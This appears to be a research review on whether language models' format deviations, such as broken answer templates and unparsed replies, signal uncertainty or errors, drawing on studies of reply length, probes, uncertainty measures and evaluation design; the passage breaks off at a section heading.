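Reply length is a much better sign of error on open-ended maths than on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected eight replies per question from eight open models. The AUROC for predicting error from length was 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Format deviations somewhat inflated the multiple-choice figures. Replies that the grader could not match to any option were longer than the rest and counted as wrong, so the scoring rule created some of the link between length and error.

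Althoubi also tested hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". Counting them gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on maths. After a correction for length, this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, so the hedges had been useful only because longer replies contain more of them. Format deviations need the same check, because a reply that breaks a short template is usually longer than one that follows it. If deviations predict errors, a word count might predict them just as well.

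Length can be a poor guide to whether a particular reply is right, even when wrong replies are much longer on average. In *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones across four benchmarks, but the two distributions overlapped too much for length alone to give a usable estimate for each answer.

Training could also make models wordy whether or not they are unsure. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) points to training on human preferences, which can reward longer replies, and describes assistants that restate the prompt or add generic caveats to simple requests. Such training may explain some of the repeated questions in the verbosity study.

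### Compliance on harder benchmarks

If uncertainty leads models to break formats, they should do so more often on harder material. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern in six open reasoning models. They paired each of 300 questions with one instruction about how to write the reasoning: use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, write in capitals, or avoid commas. The models followed the instruction in only 15.6% of their reasoning traces, compared with 57.3% of the time when it applied to reasoning written in the main reply.

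Compliance in the reasoning traces rose and fell with accuracy. The correlation between the two averaged 0.784 over the six models, ranging from 0.387 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.991 for GPT-OSS-20B. These correlations give only limited support to the hypothesis because each is calculated over five groups of questions rather than over individual questions. Each group comes from a different source, ranging from school maths to AIME competition maths. With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two of the six do.

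Length is a problem here too, because a longer trace is more likely to contain a comma or exceed a word limit. After Kwon and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlations were still positive but ranged from 0.101 to 0.990. No model followed the instructions to reason in JSON or in capitals, so the pattern must come from the other four instructions.

The study is also only indirectly relevant to answer templates, because all its instructions concern the reasoning. The final answer went inside separate tags, which the compliance scores didn't cover. Much of the low compliance probably reflects training. After extra training on 238 examples, GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%.

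*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) includes a larger comparison that does involve the final answer. The researchers asked 36 open models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer, then counted how often a pattern-matching parser failed to extract it. The table gives the share of unparsed replies for six of the models on four multiple-choice exams, ranging from elementary science (ARC-Easy) to graduate-level science (GPQA).

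| Model | ARC-Easy | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.0% | 1.6% | 17.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 2.6% | 16.1% | 25.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.1% | 2.6% | 12.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For most models, failures were much more common on the harder exams, as the weak form of the hypothesis predicts. But the researchers stopped every reply at 2,048 tokens, which would cut off more replies on hard questions. The smallest Qwen3 model is a counterexample. It almost never failed, even on GPQA, yet a model of its size is unlikely to have been more certain about graduate-level science than OLMo 3 32B.

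Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each reply was right, including the unparsed ones. Their figures imply that 44% of OLMo's unparsed replies on GPQA contained the right answer, compared with about 8% of Llama's and 6% of Apertus's. Random guessing would score 25%. A parsing failure was therefore a strong sign of a wrong or missing answer in Llama and Apertus, but a much weaker one in OLMo.

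### What models write when they don't know

Another approach is to ask questions that a model can't answer and look at the form of its reply. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) did this with lists in *From Loops to Oops*. One prompt was "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the number 1 and a space for the first item. The rings have only five colors, so after five right answers the model has nothing true to add. Other prompts asked for 25 comics by an artist who doesn't exist.

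The researchers called what came next fallback behaviours and ranked them from simplest to most complex. The simplest is repeating earlier items word for word. In the middle is degenerate text, which follows a pattern with small variations, such as a series of nearly identical web addresses. The most complex is hallucination, where the model makes up plausible items.

Stronger models used the more complex fallbacks. In the Pythia family, a set of open models that differ mainly in size, invented items about the nonexistent artists rose from roughly 15% of answers in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while repetition fell. Longer training and instruction training shifted behaviour in the same direction. Within a single list, a model usually moved toward simpler fallbacks, giving correct items first, then inventing items, then repeating itself.

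A made-up item fits the template, so it doesn't show up as a format deviation. A model that lists 25 nonexistent comics, each on its own numbered line, has followed the format. Endless repetition is much easier to detect, since it often runs into the length limit. If stronger models invent items where weaker ones repeat themselves, uncertainty should produce fewer deviations as models improve, which would make deviations a weaker signal.

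When Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-trained models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they ran out, nearly all of them produced more false items than before. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception in the main experiments, where it often stopped early or changed the subject. In a few cases, instruction training also led to more replies that continued the same sentence until they hit the length limit.

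Unlike the verbosity study, this experiment didn't measure uncertainty. Ivgi and colleagues created situations in which the model couldn't know the answer and attributed its errors to that lack of knowledge. They also note that token probabilities may not reveal the model's uncertainty, because once it starts to repeat itself or make things up, the next tokens can become very likely. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may decline to answer more often, as the leading models in Aggarwal's tests did under some prompts.

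### Broken templates around right answers

Some recent work looks at individual replies that broke a template, and much of it suggests that these failures don't reflect uncertainty. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models by adding noise to their weights, removing parts of them, or compressing them. They then asked the models the same questions in several formats, including a bare answer and a template that required the answer twice.

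At intermediate damage, 83% of errors in the answer-twice format were template violations, compared with 0.2% in the bare-answer format. Of the replies that broke the template, 79% still contained the right answer. When a model failed a question in the answer-twice format, it got the same question right as a bare answer 69% of the time. The damage had mainly impaired the models' ability to put answers they could still produce into the required form. A similar pattern appeared in function calling, where a model has to write a command for other software. About 68% of the errors that the damage caused were format failures, and 77% of these named the right function with the right inputs.

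Wang and Bagci also tested whether confidence could explain which format failed first. The answer-twice template failed before the JSON template, even though the JSON template has more tokens that must be exact and so should have been more fragile. Before running the analysis, they registered four explanations based on how confident the undamaged model was in what it had to write, but none accounted for the difference.

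These models were deliberately damaged, and undamaged models may break formats for other reasons. The comparison is still a good test of the hypothesis because it changes only the template while keeping the question the same. If a model answers correctly when asked for only the answer, but breaks a more complex template on the same question, uncertainty about the answer is unlikely to have caused the failure.

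Evidence from undamaged models is thin. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 replies, of which 1.3% did not parse. Of these failures, 47% gave several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in very long text, and 22% were output such as endlessly repeated characters. The contradictory answers are close to what the hypothesis predicts, but 1.3% of 500 is only six or seven replies, so these percentages are very uncertain. *Pramana* (2026), which trained models to follow a multi-part template from Indian logic, reports no link between parsing failures and problem difficulty, but this is based on only six failures in ten problems.

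### The weak and strong forms

The weak form of the hypothesis, that format deviations are more common when a model is uncertain, has reasonable but indirect support. Verbose replies contained less of the right answer in 63 of 70 combinations of model and dataset, and parsing failures were more common on harder exams in most open models. However, wrong answers and hard exams are only proxies for uncertainty, and length limits could explain much of the exam pattern. The weak form is most plausible for models from around 2024 with templates that require a very short answer.

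The strong form has less support. If we treat recall as the share of right answers, we can use the verbosity figures to estimate roughly how well a deviation separates wrong answers from right ones. GPT-4o on Qasper had one of the largest gaps in recall, with 44% for verbose replies and 70% for the others. Verbose replies made up 32% of the total, so by this estimate 47% of its wrong answers and 23% of its right answers were verbose, which gives an AUROC of 0.62. The averages over all models and datasets give an AUROC of about 0.55, close to the 0.56 for hedged wording in *Wrong with Confidence*.

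A low AUROC could hide a closer link with doubt, because a doubtful model sometimes guesses correctly. Althoubi calculates how much this matters. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$ on questions where a random guess is right with probability $c$, and it either knows the answer or guesses at random. The share of answers it knows, $K$, and the highest AUROC that any sign of doubt could reach are then

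$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}$$

Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of GPQA's four-option questions correctly. By this formula, it knew only 18% of the answers, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and even a perfect signal of uncertainty would have an AUROC of 0.735. On hard multiple-choice exams, evaluators should compare a signal's AUROC with the ceiling the formula gives, not with 1.

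Deviations are also a limited signal because strong models rarely produce them. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 had to give a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. They used the wrong format in at most 1.8% of 17,920 replies, and Sonnet 4 in no more than 0.04%. If a model got 20% of the questions wrong and broke the format on 1.8%, deviations would accompany only 9% of its errors, even if every deviation occurred on a wrong answer.

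Data released by Althoubi would allow a more direct test. For each of 74,944 replies, the data include the extracted answer, the grader step that produced the verdict, the length, and the reason the reply ended. An evaluator could take the replies that match no option, exclude those that hit the length limit, and check whether the rest are more common on questions where the model's other replies disagree with one another. Comparing replies of similar length would show whether format deviations give information about uncertainty that length alone does not.

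## Other causes of format deviations, and how to tell them apart

Even if a model breaks the format more often when it is uncertain, uncertainty may not be the cause. Hard questions often need longer replies, which run into length limits, and a badly written question can make a model uncertain and also leave it unable to choose one of the options. If uncertainty were the main cause of deviations, measures of it should predict which replies break the format. A model's internal state when it is about to break one template should also resemble its state before it breaks another. Researchers have found little support for either prediction.

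### Predicting compliance before the reply starts

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an internal representation. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers to predict something about the model, such as whether its reply will follow an instruction.

In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes on four small chat models from 2023 and 2024. They paired 100 writing tasks, such as a resume or a joke about a programmer, with five types of instruction: include certain words, avoid certain words, use a word a set number of times, leave placeholders, and end with a given sentence. A program checked whether each reply complied.

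The best probes read the model's state after it had processed the prompt but before it wrote anything. On tasks absent from their training data, they predicted compliance with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the model. But when Heo and colleagues trained the probes on four types of instruction and tested them on the fifth, the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.56. A larger version with 25 types of instruction also failed to generalize to new types.

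The probes' poor performance on new types of instruction is some evidence against the idea that doubt causes deviations, because every type used the same 100 tasks. If a model was unsure how to write a certain resume, it was presumably unsure under all five types, so a probe that detected this doubt should have worked on a new type. The probes seem to have learned something specific to each type of instruction. Part of their success on new tasks may come from recognising the type. For example, Phi-3-mini always complied when told how often to use a word, so a probe that recognised this instruction could predict success every time. The choice of tasks weakens this comparison, though, because a task like writing a joke has no single right answer for a model to be unsure of.

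The trained probe defines a direction in the models' representation space that points from failure towards success. When Heo and colleagues shifted representations in this direction, compliance rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, while shifts in random directions lowered it by 2 to 8. The direction therefore has some influence on what the models write.

To find out what the direction represents, they ran a sensitivity test on 20 prompts that banned certain words. They changed each prompt in three ways: by swapping the task for a more familiar one, by relaxing the instruction, and by rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning. For each kind of change they made five versions of the prompt, averaged the five representations $r_1$ to $r_5$, and subtracted the original representation $r_0$. They then compared the resulting shift with the probe's direction $d$, using the cosine of the angle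 between them:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} r_j - r_0, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\Delta \cdot d}{\lVert \Delta \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the change moved the representation exactly along the probe's direction, and 0 means the two are unrelated. In both models tested, Llama 2 7B and 13B, rephrasing matched the direction more closely than a change in familiarity or difficulty did. Compliance may therefore depend more on how a prompt is worded than on how hard it is, which fits Wang's finding that switching from first to third person broke one model's survey format. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from only 20 prompts with one type of instruction, and the test compared directions inside the models without measuring whether the altered prompts changed compliance.

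Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, came closer to the question by probing for format errors and for low confidence on the same three sets of factual questions. Their probes made a prediction only when earlier results suggested it would be right at least 90% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B had to answer in exactly three bullet points in one format test and fill in certain JSON fields in the other. The JSON probe made predictions for more than 8% of the questions in two of the sets, and at least 84% of those predictions were right. It made none for the third set. Errors in the bullet points were easier to predict.

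Separate probes predicted whether the model would be confident in its answer, as measured by perplexity or by its stated confidence. These probes typically made predictions for only about 4% of the questions.

If doubt causes format errors, the two kinds of probe should flag many of the same questions. Ashok and May reported their results separately, so the overlap is unknown. They found that probes failed to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, which suggests that format errors are detectable from a model's internal state in a way that wrong answers are not. Their accuracy figures need careful interpretation because they depend on how common format errors are. If 90% of replies followed the format, a probe that always predicted compliance would be right 90% of the time.

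### Uncertainty measures and broken instructions

A companion study, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), tested directly whether measures of uncertainty predict failures to follow instructions. It used the same four models and 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models for each of six measures.

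| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 9 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Probability of judging that the reply follows the instructions | 0.45–0.51 |
| The same, renormalised over "follows" and "does not follow" | 0.47–0.57 |
| Perplexity of the reply | 0.43–0.48 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.44–0.50 |
| Probability of the whole reply | 0.48–0.61 |

None of these is much better than guessing. The probability of the whole reply scores highest, but it falls with every added token and so partly measures length. Replies that broke instructions were longer on average, but for instructions about keywords or which language to use, the compliant replies were often longer.

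Stated confidence depended more on the quality of the writing than on whether the reply followed the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 9, Llama 2 7B gave an average confidence of 7.53 to good replies that followed the instruction and 7.42 to good replies that broke it. For poor replies, the averages were 7.00 and 6.64. Poor quality lowered confidence by 0.5 to 0.8 points, while breaking the instruction lowered it by only 0.1 to 0.4.

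To remove the effects of length and quality, Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 write replies of similar length and kept only the high-quality ones. Stated confidence then had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71 when the noncompliant replies ignored the instruction completely, but only 0.52 to 0.56 when they followed part of it, such as including one of two required words. Probes scored 0.72 to 0.79 on the complete failures and 0.51 to 0.58 on the partial ones. In this version the models judged text written by another model, so the results show how well they could detect violations of an instruction, not how unsure they were while writing.

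The models obeyed the rule against using punctuation only 10% to 24% of the time, yet the uncertainty measures were relatively good at identifying the failures. Heo and colleagues suggest that because nearly all training text contains punctuation, the tendency to use it may be too strong to override, even when the model can detect that its reply breaks the rule. This kind of deviation can occur without any uncertainty about the content.

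These results concern open writing tasks and may not hold for other kinds of task. Heo and colleagues point out that "Regular exercise strengthens muscles" and "Regular exercise reduces stress" can both be compliant replies to the same prompt. A model could be evenly split between them without being unsure of any fact. Uncertainty about the right option in a multiple-choice exam question might still be more closely linked to format compliance than these measures were.

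### Format and answer inside the model

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) showed that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, can switch format while its answer stays the same, so its format must be at least partly independent of its answer. They asked it for JSON replies to 32 simple sums, such as 73 + 28. The model always wrapped the JSON in a Markdown code block, which a strict parser could reject, but it never did so when the prompt told it not to.

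Galeone and colleagues traced the choice between bare JSON and a code block to layers 20 to 25 of the model's 26. They took the direction from the model's output weights that favours an opening curly bracket over the marks that open a code block. Adding this direction at 0.6% of the size of the model's activations removed the code block from every reply. The JSON was still valid and all the sums were right. None of 100 random directions had this effect. They also copied activations at those layers from a run that produced clean JSON into a run that would have produced a code block. The code block disappeared in all ten attempts, across Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B.

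The sums were so easy that the model was presumably certain of every answer. The experiment therefore shows that the format can change even when the model is certain, but it doesn't rule out that uncertainty can also change the format.

In the same study, the model also contained information about doubt that often had no effect on its reply. A probe perfectly separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones. Yet Gemma 2 2B made up answers to about 70% of a set of questions like these. Checking for format deviations would miss this kind of doubt, as with the invented list items in the tests by Ivgi and colleagues.

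In four of their tests on damaged models, Wang and Bagci used the undamaged model's confidence to try to predict how quickly each combination of task and format would fail. The "margin" is the gap in log-probability between the right output and the most likely wrong one.

| Confidence of the undamaged model | Median correlation with fragility | Models where it ranked the formats correctly |
|---|---|---|
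| Margins at each token that had to be exact | 0.459 | 3 of 7 |
| Effect of the format instruction, plus the answer's margin | 0.671 | 4 of 6 |
| Margin of the complete formatted reply | 0.540 | 2 of 8 |
| Margin of the first copy of the answer | 0.583 | 0 of 8 |

The best of these combined the answer's margin with how much the format instruction raised the probability of a correctly formatted reply. It accounted for 45% of the variation, based on its squared correlation. Confidence was better at predicting which tasks would fail first. The answer's margin alone explained 63% of the differences between tasks in the median model.

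Wang and Bagci also found that damage removed rare answers before common ones, such as little-known capital cities before famous ones. The correlation between how common an answer was and how long it survived was 0.40 when the model gave only the answer, but 0.21 when it had to write the answer twice. They explain the weaker correlation by saying that the template fails regardless of the answer. This suggests that many of the template failures had little to do with how well the model knew the fact, at least in damaged models.

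### Documented cases of other causes

**Missing skill** is the obvious explanation when a small model breaks a format that a larger one follows. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, had five models extract facts from 52 scientific articles. The models had to return a JSON list under a field with a set name, such as "answers". When they read one article at a time, Qwen 3.5 9B broke the format in 65.4% of its outputs, the larger Qwen 3.5 122B in 41.5%, and Gemma 4 31B in none. The usual error was a wrong field name, such as "result" or "data".

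These outputs often contained good answers. After software repaired the format, the 9B model scored 88.5% for identifying where each study took place, close to Gemma's 90.3%. Tan and colleagues describe format compliance as "orthogonal" to overall extraction quality.

But lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, because the same Qwen models almost always got the name right when they received all the articles from a field at once. Each count below is out of 390 outputs.

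| Model and input | Wrong field name | Empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one article at a time | 240 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, all articles together | 0 | 66 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B, one article at a time | 162 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B, all articles together | 1 | 39 |

Something about the single-article prompts must have led the models to use other field names. When the models were given all the articles together, the main failure was an empty list, typically on the harder steps. An empty list could mean that the model couldn't find or settle on an answer, so it is more likely than a wrong field name to be a sign of doubt. If a log labels both failures "invalid output", readers can't tell them apart.

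**Habit** can produce an even higher rate of deviations. For *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, Qian and He (2026) asked models to put the final answer to school maths problems after four hash signs. Llama 3.1 8B did this in only 1.6% of 84,416 replies. Deviation was not a sign of a wrong answer here, since replies that followed the template were right 74.9% of the time, compared with 83.4% for those that used "the answer is" instead and 76.5% for those where the grader had to take the last number.

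Qwen2.5 7B followed the template in 84.9% of its replies and put the answer in a LaTeX box in another 14.7%. Its accuracy was about 91% in both cases. In the remaining 0.4%, where the grader took the last number as the answer, accuracy was 72.1%. An unusual deviation may therefore be a better indicator of a reply's accuracy than a habitual one. However, some of the replies in that 0.4% may have hit the length limit, in which case the last number was an intermediate step.

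A prompt's wording can also mislead a model about the required format. In early trials by Wang and Bagci, the instruction "write the number twice" led models to repeat a number from the question, giving replies such as "28, 75". The researchers changed the instruction to ask for "the number that answers the question" twice.

**Length limits** can cause format failures by cutting off a reply before the model gives its answer. Qian and He varied the limit on reasoning from 0 to 2,048 tokens on competition maths problems, using a grader that looked for a boxed answer. Unfinished replies would have made short reasoning look worse than it was, so the researchers added "Final answer:" and an open box to push the model to commit to an answer.

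Even so, Tülu 3 8B was only 15.6% accurate with no space for reasoning, compared with 68.9% with 2,048 tokens. A model that stops early may be wrong or unsure only because it hasn't finished. If an evaluator forces answers out of unfinished replies and those answers vary, this doesn't show that the model would have been unsure with more space.

**Refusals and options that don't fit** are harder to distinguish from uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images and asked for the option letter in square brackets. They tried to extract each answer by pattern matching and then with a language model. Both methods failed on 7.91% of replies from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 2.93% from LLaVA-OV-8B, and no more than 0.4% from any other model.

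The researchers read the failures by hand and found three main problems: the options didn't match the question, the image didn't match the question, or the question couldn't be answered because it was ambiguous or the image was poor. Some replies were refusals. MedGemma-4B often wrote "I am not an expert", and several models asked for more context when they had to count lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Some other replies were gibberish.

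A request for more context expresses a kind of doubt about whether the question can be answered, rather than about which option is right. Measures of answer uncertainty may not detect this doubt. When Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", accuracy fell sharply while the models' measured uncertainty barely changed. On questions like these, a reply that breaks the format to object to the options could reveal a problem that is not apparent from a low entropy over the letters.

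The comparison between models does not support the hypothesis. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the most extraction failures of the 12 models but also the highest accuracy, at 47.0%. Molmo-7B had no extraction failures and the lowest accuracy, at 33.9%.

### A test that separates the causes

An evaluator can separate most of these causes by asking the same questions under different conditions. A few hundred questions with known answers, from several subjects, should be enough for a first test.

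1. Measure answer uncertainty in a separate run. For multiple-choice questions, add an opening bracket to the prompt and calculate the entropy over the letters. For open questions, collect free-form replies and see how much the answers vary. Using only the replies that parsed in the main run would leave out some of the most doubtful ones.
2. Ask each question with several templates, such as a labelled line and a JSON object, and include at least two wordings of the same template.
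3. Use two length limits. Nearly all of the model's free-form replies should fit within the longer one, and a fair number should exceed the shorter one.
4. Sample at least five replies under each condition. Greedy decoding would hide how often the model deviates.
5. Have two people sort the deviations by cause without seeing the entropy, and report how often they agree.

Each cause should leave a different pattern.

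| Cause | Change of template or wording | Longer limit | Repeated samples | Answer entropy | What readers find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the answer | Same questions tend to fail | Little change | Some fail; the rest give different answers | Higher | Several options, or hedging |
| Missing skill | More failures with complex templates | Little change | Failures on most questions | No clear link | Clear answer, faulty structure |
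| Habit or misread wording | Large change from a small rewording | Little change | Same deviation each time | No clear link | Clear answer in another form |
| Length limit | More failures where the template asks for reasoning | Most failures disappear | Longer attempts fail | Often higher, as hard questions take longer | Text stops before the answer |
| Refusal | Same topics tend to fail | Little change | Most samples fail | No clear link | The model declines |
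| Options that don't fit | Fewer failures if "None of the above" is available | Little change | Same questions fail | High or low | An objection to the question |
| Parser error | Depends on the punctuation used | Little change | Same deviation each time | No clear link | A valid answer |

These are expectations, not established results, and real failures can have more than one cause. For example, an uncertain model may reason for longer and then hit the token limit.

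A logistic regression can estimate the effects together. Let $D$ be 1 if a reply deviates and 0 if it doesn't. For question $i$ and template $t$, the model is:

$$\log\frac{P(D=1)}{P(D=0)} = \alpha + \tau_t + \beta H_i + \lambda S + \delta S H_i + \gamma W_i + u_i$$

Here $H_i$ is the answer entropy in bits, and $\tau_t$ is the effect of the template. $S$ is 1 for the short limit and 0 for the long one. $W_i$ is the logarithm of the typical length of the model's free-form replies to question $i$. The term $u_i$ accounts for some questions causing more deviations than others for unknown reasons. It is included because repeated replies to the same question aren't independent.

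The hypothesis predicts that $\beta$, the effect of one more bit of entropy under the long limit, is positive. $\delta$ measures how much stronger the link between entropy and format failure is under the short limit, where some of the failures on high-entropy questions will be unfinished replies. Adding an interaction between template and entropy would show whether the link holds for every template or only one.

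The statistical model should include length because it was an alternative explanation in the verbosity study. But the evaluator should use the length of the free-form replies, not of the reply being classified. A reply that breaks a short template is long partly because it broke the template, so adjusting for its own length could remove a real effect of uncertainty.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 200 questions, 100 with an entropy of 0 and 100 with an entropy of 1 bit, as when the model is evenly split between two options. The evaluator collects five replies to each question under each combination of two templates and two limits, for a total of 4,000 replies. The table shows the number of deviations out of 500 replies in each cell.

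| Template and limit | Confident questions | Doubtful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, long limit | 10 | 20 |
| JSON, long limit | 50 | 92 |
| Letter, short limit | 15 | 55 |
| JSON, short limit | 72 | 201 |
| All | 147 of 2,000 | 368 of 2,000 |

Much of the apparent effect of doubt on format deviations came from replies to doubtful questions running out of space. Overall, the model deviates on 18.4% of replies to doubtful questions and 7.4% of the others, a ratio of about two and a half. Among replies with the long limit, the rates are 11.2% and 6.0%, a ratio of less than two.

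The regression, without the terms for typical length and individual questions, gives these estimates:

| Term | Coefficient | Effect on the odds of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| JSON instead of a letter ($\tau$) | 1.69 | × 5.4 |
| One bit of entropy ($\beta$) | 0.71 | × 2.0 |
| Short limit, confident questions ($\lambda$) | 0.42 | × 1.5 |
| Further effect of the short limit per bit of entropy ($\delta$) | 0.67 | × 2.0 |

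The odds of a deviation are the number of deviations divided by the number of other replies. For the letter template with the long limit, the odds are 20/480 on doubtful questions, about twice the 10/490 on confident ones. Doubt does affect the odds in this example, but switching from a letter to JSON affects them much more.

The evaluator then has people read the 172 deviations that occurred under the long limit.

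| What the readers find | Confident questions | Doubtful questions |
|---|---|---|
| One clear answer in the wrong form | 50 | 62 |
| A refusal | 4 | 6 |
| An objection to the question or its options | 2 | 16 |
| Several options, or no choice because the model is unsure | 4 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 112 |

There are 52 more deviations on the doubtful questions than on the confident ones. Replies that waver between options account for 24 of the extra deviations, and objections to the question account for 14. A flawed question can both raise the entropy and lead the model to object instead of following the format, which would appear in the regression as an effect of doubt. Even under the long limit, only 32 of the 172 deviations (19%) show doubt about the answer.

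The evaluator could test the remaining link by reducing the doubt itself, for example by adding the missing fact to each doubtful question while leaving the options and the template unchanged. If the 112 deviations fall to about 60, doubt probably caused the difference. If they stay near 112, something else about those questions is making the model break the format.

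## Using deviations as a warning of doubtful answers

An evaluator can use format deviations as a warning without knowing the cause. If replies that break the template are wrong more often than other replies, they are worth checking, whether the model was in doubt, the question was flawed or the reply hit the length limit. The value of the warning depends on what share of the flagged replies are wrong and what share of all errors it catches.

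### An informative flag that misses most errors

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% right. It breaks the template on 2% of the questions it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. A person reads the answer in each reply that breaks the template, so a formatting failure doesn't by itself count as a wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
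| Deviation | 16 | 20 | 36 | 56% |
| No deviation | 784 | 180 | 964 | 19% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

An evaluator with time to check only 36 answers would find 20 errors by checking the flagged ones, compared with about seven by checking 36 at random. But 180 of the 200 errors have no flag, so correcting every flagged error would raise accuracy only from 80% to 82%. An answer without a flag is almost as likely to be wrong as one picked at random.

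For a yes/no signal, the AUROC has a simple form. If $h$ is the share of wrong answers that the signal flags and $f$ is the share of right answers that it flags, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h-f}{2}$$

Here that is 0.5 plus half of 0.08, or 0.54. The AUROC depends on the difference between the two rates, which is only eight points. The chance that a flagged answer is wrong depends on their ratio:

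$$\text{odds of error with a flag} = \text{odds of error without checking} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a flag is five times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, the odds that a flagged answer is wrong are 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, a probability of 56%. A flag that appeared on 0.1% of wrong answers and 0.02% of right ones would give the same 56%, but its AUROC would be 0.5004, where 0.5 is chance.

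The 56% also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model got 95% of the questions right and deviated at the same two rates, it would deviate on 5 wrong answers and 19 right ones, so only 21% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

### How often recent models break templates

The invented flag appears on 3.6% of replies, but several recent models break templates much less often. *The Hot Mess of AI* collected 17,920 replies from each model at each of several reasoning budgets. o3-mini never used the wrong format, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 3 to 8 times per budget (0.02–0.04%), and o4-mini did so 161 to 327 times (0.90–1.82%). o4-mini's rate was lowest with the smallest budget and highest with the middle one.

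*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests models, including newer ones, on laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models produced no misformatted replies in 1,490 attempts each. Other models had misformatting rates of up to 12.1%.

The table shows how well a flag would work at such rates if 20% of a model's answers were wrong. One column assumes wrong answers deviate five times as often as right ones, as in the example above. The last column assumes every deviation occurs on a wrong answer, which is the best possible case.

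| Model | Misformatted replies | Errors flagged at a ratio of five | Errors flagged at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (highest rate) | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.7% | 2% | 3% |
| o4-mini (highest rate) | 1.82% | 5% | 9% |
| Inkling | 1.9% | 5% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2% | 12% | 21% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.1% | 34% | 61% |

Flagging format deviations would miss almost every error from the most compliant models, even if every deviation came from doubt. It could be useful for GLM 5.2, but only if that model's deviations fall mainly on wrong answers, which the published counts don't show. The deviation rate is again a poor guide to ability, since Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Terra, which never broke the format.

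Strong models can still have high rates of format failure when the task is hard or the template fits it badly. For example, Temkit could not parse 22.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's yes/no judgments. *Relay-Bench* (2026) links problems from several subjects into chains, and its parser could read a final answer in only 50 of 90 replies from three models. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest readable answers, and only one of them was wrong. It may have withheld answers that the other models would have guessed, but some of its missing answers were refusals, including every reply to one group of encoded problems.

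A missing answer is also a different kind of warning, because any reader can see that it is missing. A deviation is most useful as a warning when the reply still contains an answer that someone might otherwise trust.

When a model fails a question, it usually still gives an answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. A language model graded the replies, so they didn't have to fit a strict template. Of 5,823 failed replies, only 271 had no answer, because of a refusal, the length limit or a technical fault. The other 95% were wrong answers.

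### Signals that cover more of the errors

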